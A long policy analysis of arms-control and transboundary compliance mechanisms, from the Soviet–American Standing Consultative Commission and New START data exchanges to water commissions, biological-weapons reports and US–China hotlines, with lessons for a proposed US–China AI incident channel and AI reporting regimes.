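The State Department report lists eight American questions and six Soviet ones. The remaining ten ended as follows.

| Raised by | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Growing concealment of weapons work, 1974 | By early 1975 the Americans judged that it was no longer expanding |
| United States | Soviet report that excess ABM test launchers were gone, when several did not fully meet the procedures | The Americans put their complaint on record; the launchers had no strategic value |
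| United States | New ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, 1975 | The Soviets named Kamchatka as an existing test range; both sides clarified how to set up new ones |
| United States | Net over a silo at a test range, 1977 | The Soviets said the agreement did not apply, then removed the net |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over American missile silos | The Americans almost halved their size in 1977 and gave them up in 1979 |
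| Soviet Union | 177 disused American launchers | The Americans supplied information; SALT II left the launchers out |
| Soviet Union | Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | The Americans explained its purpose and believed this was enough |
| Soviet Union | Press leaks about the commission | The two sides discussed privacy; the Soviets last formally complained in March 1978 |
| Soviet Union | One detail in the dismantling of an ABM site in Montana | The Americans showed photographs from before and after |
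| Soviet Union | New early-warning radars in the United States, 1978 | The Americans gave technical data; the Soviets took note |

The near balance between the two lists is weak evidence of which side was behaving better. Buchheim testified that the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics, and Graybeal thought they had raised the disused launchers, some of which now belonged to farmers, partly to keep the numbers even. He considered only one Soviet complaint during his time legitimate, which was about the shelters the Americans used to protect their silos from the weather while working on them.

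A government visibly changed its conduct in four of the fourteen cases: the SA-5 radar, the late launchers, the net and the shelters. Most of the others ended in an explanation. Buchheim told the committee in writing that whenever the United States had raised a concern, either the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had removed the worry. Neither happened in the case of the SS-19.

### What the critics saw

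The Heritage Foundation accepted most of the facts in the State Department's account, an earlier version of which had appeared in February 1978. But it thought they showed a pattern in which the Soviets looked for loose wording, did what they wanted until someone complained, and stopped once they had what they needed. It suggested that they had removed the net, like the radar, when they had enough test data. It also asked, about Kamchatka, how long a government could continue a questionable activity before anyone demanded an explanation.

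This is close to the enforcement view of Downs and colleagues. If a government faces no penalty when a complaint comes late, it can break the agreement until the other side complains and then stop. The best reply from the commission's defenders is that the Soviets gained little. The State Department considered the Kamchatka radar and the excess test launchers strategically insignificant, and Graybeal did not believe that the Soviets would sign an agreement they had to break to reach their military objectives. This is a better defense of Soviet conduct than of the commission, because a state that never meant to cheat needs little deterrence.

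The critics later ran the American side of the commission. In 1985 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion article by someone who had worked at the US arms control agency, Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use the meetings only to accuse the Soviets, and forbade him to explore doubtful practices jointly with them. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, however, President Reagan referred to extensive exchanges with the Soviets in the commission about non-compliance.

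Both could be true, because trading accusations is a form of exchange. The commission's rules had not changed since 1973, and it still met twice a year. But the largest dispute of the decade, over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, ended only when the Soviet leader conceded it in a letter to the American president. A government cannot judge a commission like this by its rules or meeting schedule, because either party can keep attending after it has stopped trying to solve anything.

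### The price of secrecy

The commission's regulations made its proceedings private and allowed it to publish them only if both commissioners agreed. But Graybeal added that the Americans had made clear, while negotiating this rule, that no commissioner could veto a decision by the US government to publish.

Buchheim's main defense of privacy was that it worked. The two sides could speak candidly, even using the word "cheating". He thought the Americans were preoccupied with catching the Soviets cheating, and the Soviets were just as preoccupied with not being called liars and cheats around the world. The Soviets would accept blunt language in a closed room but not "out in the street". Graybeal argued that privacy also let officials clear up an odd observation before outsiders declared a violation and decided the agreements were collapsing.

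Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating, and he warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out what the United States could detect. He knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had kept the United States from making its argument.

Buchheim acknowledged that the rule conflicted with the American preference for openness and said he had no complete answer for people troubled by it. His partial answer was that six congressional committees received a record of any understanding the commission reached. Senator John Glenn asked about cases where officials in Washington decided not to raise a concern in the first place. Buchheim did not think Congress heard about those decisions, although the CIA did share its monitoring reports with the intelligence committees. Glenn suspected an administration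 that had just spent millions of dollars promoting a treaty would not be eager to announce a major violation of it. Graybeal disagreed, saying that an official who believed in arms control would want to deal with a suspicion early, before it festered and undermined the agreement.

Muskie said the political problem was that people are more inclined to believe a specific accusation that gets no specific answer than a general assurance that all is well. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, had made such accusations in *Reader's Digest*. Graybeal thought one of these articles stretched the facts considerably, but he told the senators so in a closed session.

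Secrecy also kept outside experts from checking the commission's work. The dismantling procedures, its main achievement, were still secret in 1979 at the Soviets' request, so an independent specialist could not have checked whether a half-demolished silo complied with them.

### The missile with a red box

The later START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, had its own consultative body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, whose work was mostly routine. For example, the US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) records a Russian demonstration connected with confirming that one missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it.

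START prohibited any increase in the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. It also required a new type to differ substantially from existing ones, so that a government could not evade the ban by renaming an old missile. Russia was then producing only the Topol-M, which carried one warhead, while its older missiles with several warheads were reaching the end of their service lives. Podvig and Woolf explain that the only practical way for Russia to maintain the number of warheads on its land-based missiles was to put several on the Topol-M.

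Russia tested such a missile in May 2007 and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Russian Missiles May Reveal Intent of East-West Partnership* quotes the announcement, in which Russia acknowledged that the developers had used Topol-M technologies.

A new type normally needed visible differences related to its function, so that inspectors could tell it from the old one. The RS-24 had none, so the commission agreed on a substitute and set it out in a December 2007 statement, which the US Department of Defense has published. The launch canisters of the RS-24 prototype would leave the factory with a removable red section at the front and a four-digit number painted on the left side.

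Podvig and Woolf present this as an example of how flexible a treaty can be when both parties want to avoid a dispute. They also say the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, arguably a militarily significant one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not have deployed otherwise. By all indications, both governments knew this. The United States apparently made a political decision not to pursue the matter, which never became a formal compliance question.

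The red section solved a real problem by letting American monitors at the factory tell which missile was in which canister. But the ban was meant to limit warheads, which the painted section did not do, so in that respect the commission allowed a breach.

Washington may have had sensible reasons not to insist on the rule in 2007, since doing so might have gained only a two-year delay and started a quarrel. START had two years left, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2024* (2024) dates the first deployment of the RS-24 to 2010, after the treaty had expired. Its successor, New START, had its own commission but did not repeat the ban. By 2024 the Bulletin counted 204 RS-24 launchers with an estimated four warheads each, or 816 in all.

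The two governments described the missile as something the rule allowed, when they could have openly waived the rule, so the formal record contains no violation and no amendment. Unanimity lets one party block everything, as Russia could when it denied American accusations about the 9M729 cruise missile, and this is the usual complaint about it. It also lets two willing governments excuse each other, which is hard for anyone else to notice when the commission meets in private.

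### Commissioners who are not delegates

The United States and Canada took a different approach to the rivers and lakes on their border. Their Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 created the International Joint Commission, which has three members from each country. Each member makes a solemn declaration to act impartially and is not meant to take instructions from their government. A majority can decide, and members may vote with those from the other country.

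The commission approves certain dams and other works that change water levels across the border. It also investigates questions that the governments refer to it. For these investigations it normally appoints a board of specialists from both countries, holds public hearings and publishes a report. Neither government has to accept the report's recommendations.

A recommendation can still be enough to stop a project. In 1988 the commission advised against a proposed coal mine in British Columbia because it threatened fish that migrated from Montana, and nobody built the mine. The two governments had a shared account of the facts, and anyone who wanted to build the mine would have had to argue against that account in public. The Standing Consultative Commission could not produce a shared public account, because each side brought its own evidence and the public saw none of it.

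The US–Canada commission's weak point is how questions are referred to it. The treaty lets either government refer a question alone, but by custom they do it together, so a reluctant government can keep a subject from the commission for years. Coal mines in British Columbia's Elk Valley release selenium into water that flows into Montana and Idaho. Selenium can deform fish and prevent them from reproducing. The Ktunaxa, an Indigenous people on both sides of the border, spent more than a decade asking for an investigation. The American government eventually supported one, while Canada still refused.

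The commissioners also disagreed among themselves. In 2018 the American members complained to the State Department that their Canadian colleagues would not endorse a report with the latest evidence on selenium. The governments did not refer the matter to the commission until March 2024, when the pollution had been a known problem for many years. They asked for a two-year study, and a board with members from both countries and from Indigenous nations could then bring together data that the parties had argued over separately.

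A US-China commission on AI built this way could tell both governments, and everyone else, what a panel of specialists from the two countries believed about a disputed risk. But the two governments would probably not send it the questions that either of them most wanted to avoid.

### Minutes that become binding

The International Boundary and Water Commission of the United States and Mexico is closer to the Soviet–American model, but differs in the legal effect of its decisions. It has an American and a Mexican section, each led by an engineer who answers to that country's government, and both sections must agree. Under a 1944 treaty, the commissioners record each decision in a numbered "minute" and send it to their governments, and it binds both countries once both governments approve it. If a government does not respond within 30 days, it is treated as having approved, except where the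 treaty requires specific approval.

Graybeal had warned the senators that Soviet silence about an American statement never meant agreement. On the Mexican border, however, silence counts as agreement, at least for ordinary decisions, which makes it harder for a ministry to block one by not responding. The minutes are also public, so a farmer or a newspaper can find out what the governments have promised.

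This method lets the two countries adapt an old treaty without renegotiating it. In the 1960s Mexican farmers complained that the Colorado River water arriving from the United States was too salty for their crops. The 1944 treaty guaranteed Mexico a quantity of water but did not clearly guarantee its quality. Minute 242, adopted in 1973, limited the salinity. The United States, the more powerful country, accepted a new obligation that corrected its own conduct.

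A minute cannot make a government deliver what it lacks or does not want to give up. The 1944 treaty requires Mexico to deliver an average of 350,000 acre-feet (about 430 million cubic metres) a year to the United States from six tributaries of the Rio Grande over each five-year cycle. In an "extraordinary drought" Mexico may make up a shortfall in the next cycle, but the treaty does not define the term. Mexico fell far behind after 2020. Minute 331, of November 2024, gave it more ways to deliver the water it owed, including from other rivers.

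When the cycle ended in October 2025, Mexico had delivered only about half the water it owed. The shortfall was public because the commission's two sections measure the flow together and publish the figures. That December President Trump threatened an extra 5 per cent tariff on Mexican goods, and within days the governments announced that Mexico would release 202,000 acre-feet. The commission had measured the flow and written the options, but the pressure on Mexico came from outside the commission.

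The 1944 treaty provides no judge to settle disagreements between the commissioners, so these go back to the two governments. By contrast, a question that the Permanent Indus Commission of India and Pakistan cannot resolve can go to a neutral expert or a court.

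## How routine data exchange works and what it reveals

The Standing Consultative Commission had little routine data to work from. By contrast, New START, the last nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, required each government to send the other detailed figures about its own weapons on a fixed schedule. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026. For at least its first nine years, it was probably the best example of two rivals routinely reporting to each other and checking what they received.

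### The reporting cycle

Two governments cannot compare numbers until they agree on what to count. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, this meant the warheads mounted on missiles ready for use. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimates in *The Aftermath* that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers. Even an accurate American declaration therefore left out hundreds of weapons, many of which crews could load within days or weeks.

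Each side then supplied a baseline and updated it every six months. The parties had 30 days after each period to send the new figures, according to the US Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Every update gave the total number of deployed warheads, separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base open to inspection. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number.

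Between updates, the governments had to notify each other when a weapon changed location or status. For example, if a submarine's missiles were removed during long maintenance, their warheads no longer counted. The other side could then adjust its total without waiting for the next update. By 1 February 2023, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal digest published for the American Society of International Law.

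The recipients could compare these figures with satellite images and their own inspectors' findings. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 between them.

When something did not match, a government could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Some of these questions were hard to resolve. The US Navy had sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to keep within the limits. Russian officials complained about how little the Navy had changed and doubted that they could regularly verify that the tubes were still sealed, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. They had some reason to worry, because in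 July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for reopening the tubes after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists expects that work to take several months, if not years.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

Satellite photographs of a missile silo cannot show how many warheads the missile carries, so New START provided for Type One inspections. A team arrived at a missile or submarine base at short notice, and the hosts declared the number of warheads on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes.

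The procedure worked mainly because the hosts committed to a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. A host could be sure of passing only if all its figures were right.

Each side could count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year in this way. If a fraction *p* of the missiles carry more warheads than declared, and inspectors choose *n* missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one false figure is roughly

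1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a government cheats on 5 per cent of its missiles. Ten inspections a year have about a 40 per cent chance of catching it within one year and about a 92 per cent chance within five. If it cheats on one missile in 500, the chance in a year is only 2 per cent. So the inspections were fairly good at exposing a programme of cheating but poor at finding a single extra warhead. This is close to the customary standard, which is to detect militarily significant violations in time. Real inspectors could also do better than random selection, because notifications and satellite images might point them to a suspicious base.

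Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations in *Nukes Without Limits* that inspections had also helped American intelligence understand the structure of Russia's forces, and that Russia had learned about American forces the same way.

### How the exchange stopped

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they kept sending notifications, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* gives a total of 23,609 notifications by 7 April 2022. Based on the figure for February 2023, the two governments sent about six a day over the ten months in between, but nobody went to a base during that time to check any of them.

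New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had last met in October 2021, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of security agreements (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause on inspections, and on 8 August it gave notice that it would conduct one. The next day Russia declared all of its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that the treaty's exemption clause was meant for particular conditions at particular facilities, and that Russia had named none.

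A commission is supposed to take up this kind of disagreement. A session was due in November 2022, but Russia postponed it four days beforehand and then refused to set a new date. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach for refusing inspections and failing to convene the commission.

President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing. His foreign ministry promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches, but on 28 February Russia stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required.

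The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and responded in stages, listed in the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In March it withheld its half-yearly database. In June it also stopped sending treaty notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and declined to share measurements from missile test flights. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

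Russia never resumed sharing its data. Withholding data in response is fair and legally straightforward, but it works only if the other government wants the information. By then Moscow had decided it could do without American data, perhaps because the United States publishes so much about its forces. In May 2023 the United States even released its own totals for the sake of transparency.

In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the main limits for one more year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. The two countries' negotiators had discussed the subject in Abu Dhabi, and Axios reported that they were considering an informal extension of at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman said an informal extension was hard to imagine, according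 to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the matter. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

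### What each side could still see

Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The previous declaration gave 1,474. Since the total could rise by 75 between two updates, American analysts could not use an old figure to decide whether Russia was still within the limit.

Even without inspections and data exchanges, the US Department of State reported with high confidence that Russia had carried out no large-scale activity above the treaty limits in 2024. But it also judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department based the second judgement on national technical means. The department conceded that even inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number.

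Washington could still assess Russia's nuclear forces in 2024 without the data exchange, but the damage from losing it builds up over time. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* had predicted that each side would grow less confident in its estimate of the other's warheads, because every estimate starts from an aging baseline. An analyst who can no longer rule out a high number may plan for it.

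In the late 1980s, the two governments had also agreed, separately from New START, to notify each other of ballistic missile launches and major strategic exercises. The United States kept sending both kinds of notice after it withheld the notifications under New START. On the day New START expired, American and Russian officers agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported.

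The end of the treaty made satellites more important but also removed its ban on interfering with them. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if an early-warning satellite is now blinded, intelligence analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. A co-author of *The Aftermath* has proposed that states deliberately make their launchers and bombers easier for each other's satellites to count. This could replace part of what the inspectors did, but probably not their count of the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

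American legislators also lost information when New START expired. When the Senate approved the treaty, it required the executive branch to report every year on how the treaty was working, certify that American satellites could monitor it, and brief senators before and after each commission meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* recommends that Congress write such duties into ordinary law so they don't depend on a treaty.

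### The biological weapons reports

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce doubts and suspicions about one another's work.

The reports are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Members use the forms to give information on research laboratories and biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, relevant laws, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. They last revised the forms substantially in 1991.

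Participation is rising, with a record 113 members reporting in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members (57 per cent) had reported that year, according to a 2025 background document by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that the share had been below half until 2021. They also raise doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

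In August 2025 the head of the support unit, Daniel Feakes, gave members more detailed figures, recorded in a transcript of the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Only 67 members had met that year's April deadline. Another 35 had never reported, down from 62 in 2020. About 35 per cent of the 102 reports received by then were open to the public, and only other members could read the rest, so an outside scientist could read that year's report for roughly one member in five.

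The other members can read all of these reports but mostly don't. When the unit polled about 60 officials responsible for their countries' dealings with the convention, about 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent, or about four people, did so regularly. The officials were attending a workshop on the convention, so they were probably more interested than most.

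Part of the problem is administrative weakness, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Some officials told the unit that they had no legal power to demand information from the laboratories and ministries that held it. Of those polled, 42 per cent had helped prepare reports for only one or two years. The unit has held 55 training events since 2022, and first-time reports have become more common. Training will help officials who don't know what to write, but it won't stop a government from hiding information deliberately.

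The Soviet Union joined the exchange when it began in 1987, while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which its reports did not disclose. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989 and told British officials about the work. Russia did not acknowledge the offensive programme until its yearly report in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect the programme on the lack of verification and too much reliance on states' own reports.

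A careful reader in 1987 might not have caught the lie, because much of the equipment in a weapons laboratory can also be used for vaccine research, and there was no inspector to ask what the staff were growing. Feakes told members that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed for judging compliance. This is a fair defence of the system, but it means a full set of reports, all on time, would not establish that members were obeying the ban.

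Of the officials polled, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports together, but they would need a functioning meeting to do so. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for the convention's annual meeting, which was planned for three days. They could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and closed the meeting on the first day, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). CBW Events, which publishes accounts of these meetings, reports that delegates were told the session would be purely procedural. About a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia's position, but this made no difference because the meeting acts by consensus.

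### River data withheld in a crisis

The Brahmaputra flows from Tibet into north-eastern India and then Bangladesh, and floods most summers. Under a memorandum first signed in 2002, China sent India data on water levels, flow and rainfall from three stations in Tibet during the flood season. A second memorandum, from 2005, covered the Sutlej, farther west.

India could check these figures against its own gauges when the water arrived, whereas readers of the BWC reports had no comparable check. But the figures were useful mainly because they arrived before the water did. Forecasters need to know what will reach Assam in the next few days, and even an accurate reading is of little use to them after the flood.

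In June 2017 Indian and Chinese troops began a standoff at Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim. India's foreign ministry said in August that it had received no river data from China that season. China said it was renovating its stations after flood damage. India could not inspect them, but Bangladeshi officials told the BBC that they were still receiving Chinese data on the same river. This makes the renovation a weak explanation, though it doesn't prove that China withheld the data because of the standoff.

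China resumed the exchange in 2018. The memorandum on the Sutlej then lapsed in 2020, the year soldiers from both countries died in a border clash, and the one on the Brahmaputra lapsed in 2023. In July 2025 China began building an enormous dam on the Brahmaputra, so India was losing regular data just as it had more reason to want it. The next month, China agreed to share information in emergencies, on humanitarian grounds. India has itself stopped sending Pakistan routine data on the Indus.

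Data exchange on the rivers and under New START has the same weakness. A government that sends data every year while relations are good can stop within weeks when they turn bad, which is when the other side needs the data most. The sender may also find that withholding data is an easy way to apply pressure. Any AI agreement between the United States and China would face this problem, since their AI talks already take place at the same time as their trade disputes.

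### What AI developers report to the OECD

The closest thing to routine international reporting on AI comes from companies. As part of the Hiroshima process, the G7 governments agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and published the first reports in April.

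Twenty organisations took part in the first round. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu, some much smaller companies and a school. Meta and xAI did not take part, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The questionnaire has seven parts. It asks how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, manages them and protects its information, and what it publishes about its systems. It also covers internal governance and incident handling, ways of marking AI-generated content, safety research, and work that benefits society. Most questions are about procedures, and organisations answer in their own words. A developer can describe its approach to testing at length without giving the results for any particular model or the compute it used in training.

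The OECD analysed the 20 reports in September 2025. It found that developers assessed risk in many ways, from running technical tests to having specialists try to make a system misbehave. Only some large technology companies reported tools such as watermarks for tracing AI-generated content. These findings are useful for learning what developers choose to describe, but they cannot show whether developers do what they describe, because the OECD does not verify the answers and the framework gives nobody else the right to verify them.

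One advantage of the Hiroshima reports over the biological ones is that anyone can read them. A journalist can check whether a company that promises to publish its safety tests has done so, but not whether it ran the tests properly or held back a model that failed them.

Company reports are weaker than New START's declarations from the first step of the cycle. Under the treaty's detailed definition, a Russian figure of 1,549 warheads was either right or wrong. But "thorough" has no agreed definition, so nothing an outsider discovers would clearly contradict a company's statement that it carries out thorough testing before release. Even a well-informed critic would have no formal compliance question to raise and no commission to raise it in.

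The timetable is also slow for AI. Under the framework, organisations are expected to update their reports about once a year, and by then a developer may have replaced the models it last reported on. The United States and Russia updated their figures on warheads and missiles every six months and sent notifications in between, even though those weapons stay in service for decades.

### How much of what is owed gets tested

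Here is an invented example. Suppose that 100 governments join an AI agreement, and that each must send a yearly report with 50 entries on its data centres, training runs and safety tests. Together they owe 5,000 entries. Only 55 per cent of the governments report, and 60 per cent of those reports are complete, which leaves 33 complete reports with 1,650 entries. The other parties have some independent way to check 30 per cent of these, and they check every one they can:

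0.55 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.099.

They have therefore tested 495 entries, about 10 per cent of what the parties owe. The organisers could still truthfully announce that a majority had reported.

The tested share would rise to 18 per cent if every government took part and nothing else changed, and to 33 per cent if participation stayed the same but the parties could check every entry in the complete reports. It is usually easier to persuade more governments to fill in a form than to accept checks, so an agreement's managers will be tempted to work on participation and treat the extra reports as progress.

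The 10 per cent would probably not be a fair sample either. Outsiders can most easily check whether a government has passed a law or a large building exists, and governments have little reason to lie about what others can see. The sensitive entries, such as what a laboratory trained last month, would mostly fall in the other 90 per cent.

New START's inspectors tested even less by this measure, since ten missiles a year was about 2 per cent of what Russia had deployed. But the inspectors chose which missile to check after the hosts had declared a warhead count for every missile at the base, so the hosts could not limit false figures to missiles they knew would not be checked.

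## How incident notifications and hotlines work

Yearly reports come too late to help during an accident, so governments also accept duties to notify one another and set up hotlines to carry the messages. An agreement can provide one without the other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a hotline for AI incidents, but neither accepted a duty to use it.

### The parts of a notification duty

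Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the triggering event is an accident at a reactor or other nuclear facility that releases radioactive material or is likely to. The threshold is that the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. The convention requires notification "forthwith" but doesn't set a limit in hours.

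After a nuclear accident, the state responsible for the facility must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any state that the release may affect. Each party names a contact point in advance. The first message includes the time, place and nature of the accident, and later ones add the likely cause, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps. A state that receives a message may ask for more information, and the sender must reply promptly as far as it reasonably can. Recipients have no right to send inspectors.

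Negotiators face a trade-off over most of these parts. If the reporting threshold is low, officials get so many messages that they stop reading them. If it is high, the sender can easily decide that nothing reportable has happened. A short deadline makes officials report before they understand the accident, while a long one lets rumours arrive before the report.

Notification can also fail when the sender does everything required, because the receiving government may not pass the notice to the people who need it. In December 1994 Norway told Russia and other governments that it would launch a research rocket to study the northern lights. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews who saw the rocket on 25 January 1995 and thought it might be an American missile. Officers activated the case that President Boris Yeltsin would use to order a nuclear strike before they established that the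 rocket was no threat.

### Two navies and their yearly reviews

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, crossed each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

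The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and told captains to signal their intentions. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, so captains still had to judge what distance was safe. Each navy also had to broadcast warnings of any activity that would endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days in advance.

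After a collision or near miss, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés in Moscow and Washington. Once a year, officers from each side met to review the incidents, often with photographs and charts. Both sides had been present at every incident, so each could check the other's account against its own records. A government that hears about an accident inside a foreign AI laboratory has no records of its own to check the account against.

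American accounts usually put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The agreement probably caused some of the decline, but it is hard to say how much. The navies signed it at a high point in relations, when both already wanted fewer collisions, the selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe. The American fleet also shrank sharply after the Vietnam War, so fewer ships could be involved in incidents. The counts also depend on which incidents officers chose to call serious.

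Two facts suggest the agreement helped. The Soviet navy spent far more time in distant waters in the 1970s than before, which should have produced more incidents. And although relations were very bad by 1983, the yearly reviews continued and the number of incidents had not returned to its old level.

The reviews could do little about deliberate conduct. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The captains on both sides were carrying out their governments' policy. The governments addressed the cause in September 1989 by agreeing on how to interpret the law on passage.

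### Nuclear accidents since Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms went off that morning at a Swedish power station and Swedish diplomats started asking questions. Governments adopted the notification convention five months later.

States have seldom needed to use the convention. The only later accident on a scale comparable to Chernobyl was at Fukushima in March 2011. Japan began informing the International Atomic Energy Agency on the first day, though other governments complained that the information came slowly and lacked detail. The agency hears of many smaller radiation events, but nearly all fall below the convention's threshold, and states report those voluntarily if at all.

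In June 2008, Slovenia erred on the side of disclosure by alerting its neighbours to a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear power station, although no radiation escaped. Officials mistakenly sent some of the first notices on a form meant for exercises.

Russia did the opposite in 2017. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists from many countries traced it to the southern Urals, most probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied any accident there and notified nobody. The concentrations elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply even if Mayak was the source. Other governments learned of both the 1986 and 2017 releases from their own instruments. They never got an explanation of the 2017 release that satisfied them.

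The convention also lets states choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with a similar exemption would leave out the military systems that governments worry about most.

### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but American officials have repeatedly found nobody willing to talk in a crisis.

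| Date | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin took President Bill Clinton's call about a week later |
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan | The American ambassador's calls went unanswered for hours |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China suspended the military line and cancelled several sets of talks |
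| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary |

In 2021 the White House official Kurt Campbell complained that the line had rung for hours in an empty room. The US and China agreed in November 2023 to restore military contact but have made only limited use of the line since, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, UA.News' summary of a South China Morning Post report. Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

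These silences were mostly deliberate, which makes them harder to fix than a technical fault. Chinese officials have compared hotlines to seat belts that encourage American drivers to speed. They would rather the United States stopped its surveillance flights near China than made them safer. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. And an officer in Beijing may have no authority to speak until the leadership has settled its position.

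### What the two governments have said about the AI channel

American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats at the talks before the September summit (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The alerts might include warnings of rogue AI agents anywhere in the world, and notices that an autonomous system had done something the other side could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. It was unclear how much of this China wanted.

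At the summit the governments agreed only to establish a channel for AI incidents. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Such a notification is narrower than a warning about rogue agents anywhere, because it would leave out an agent that criminals built from a third country's model.

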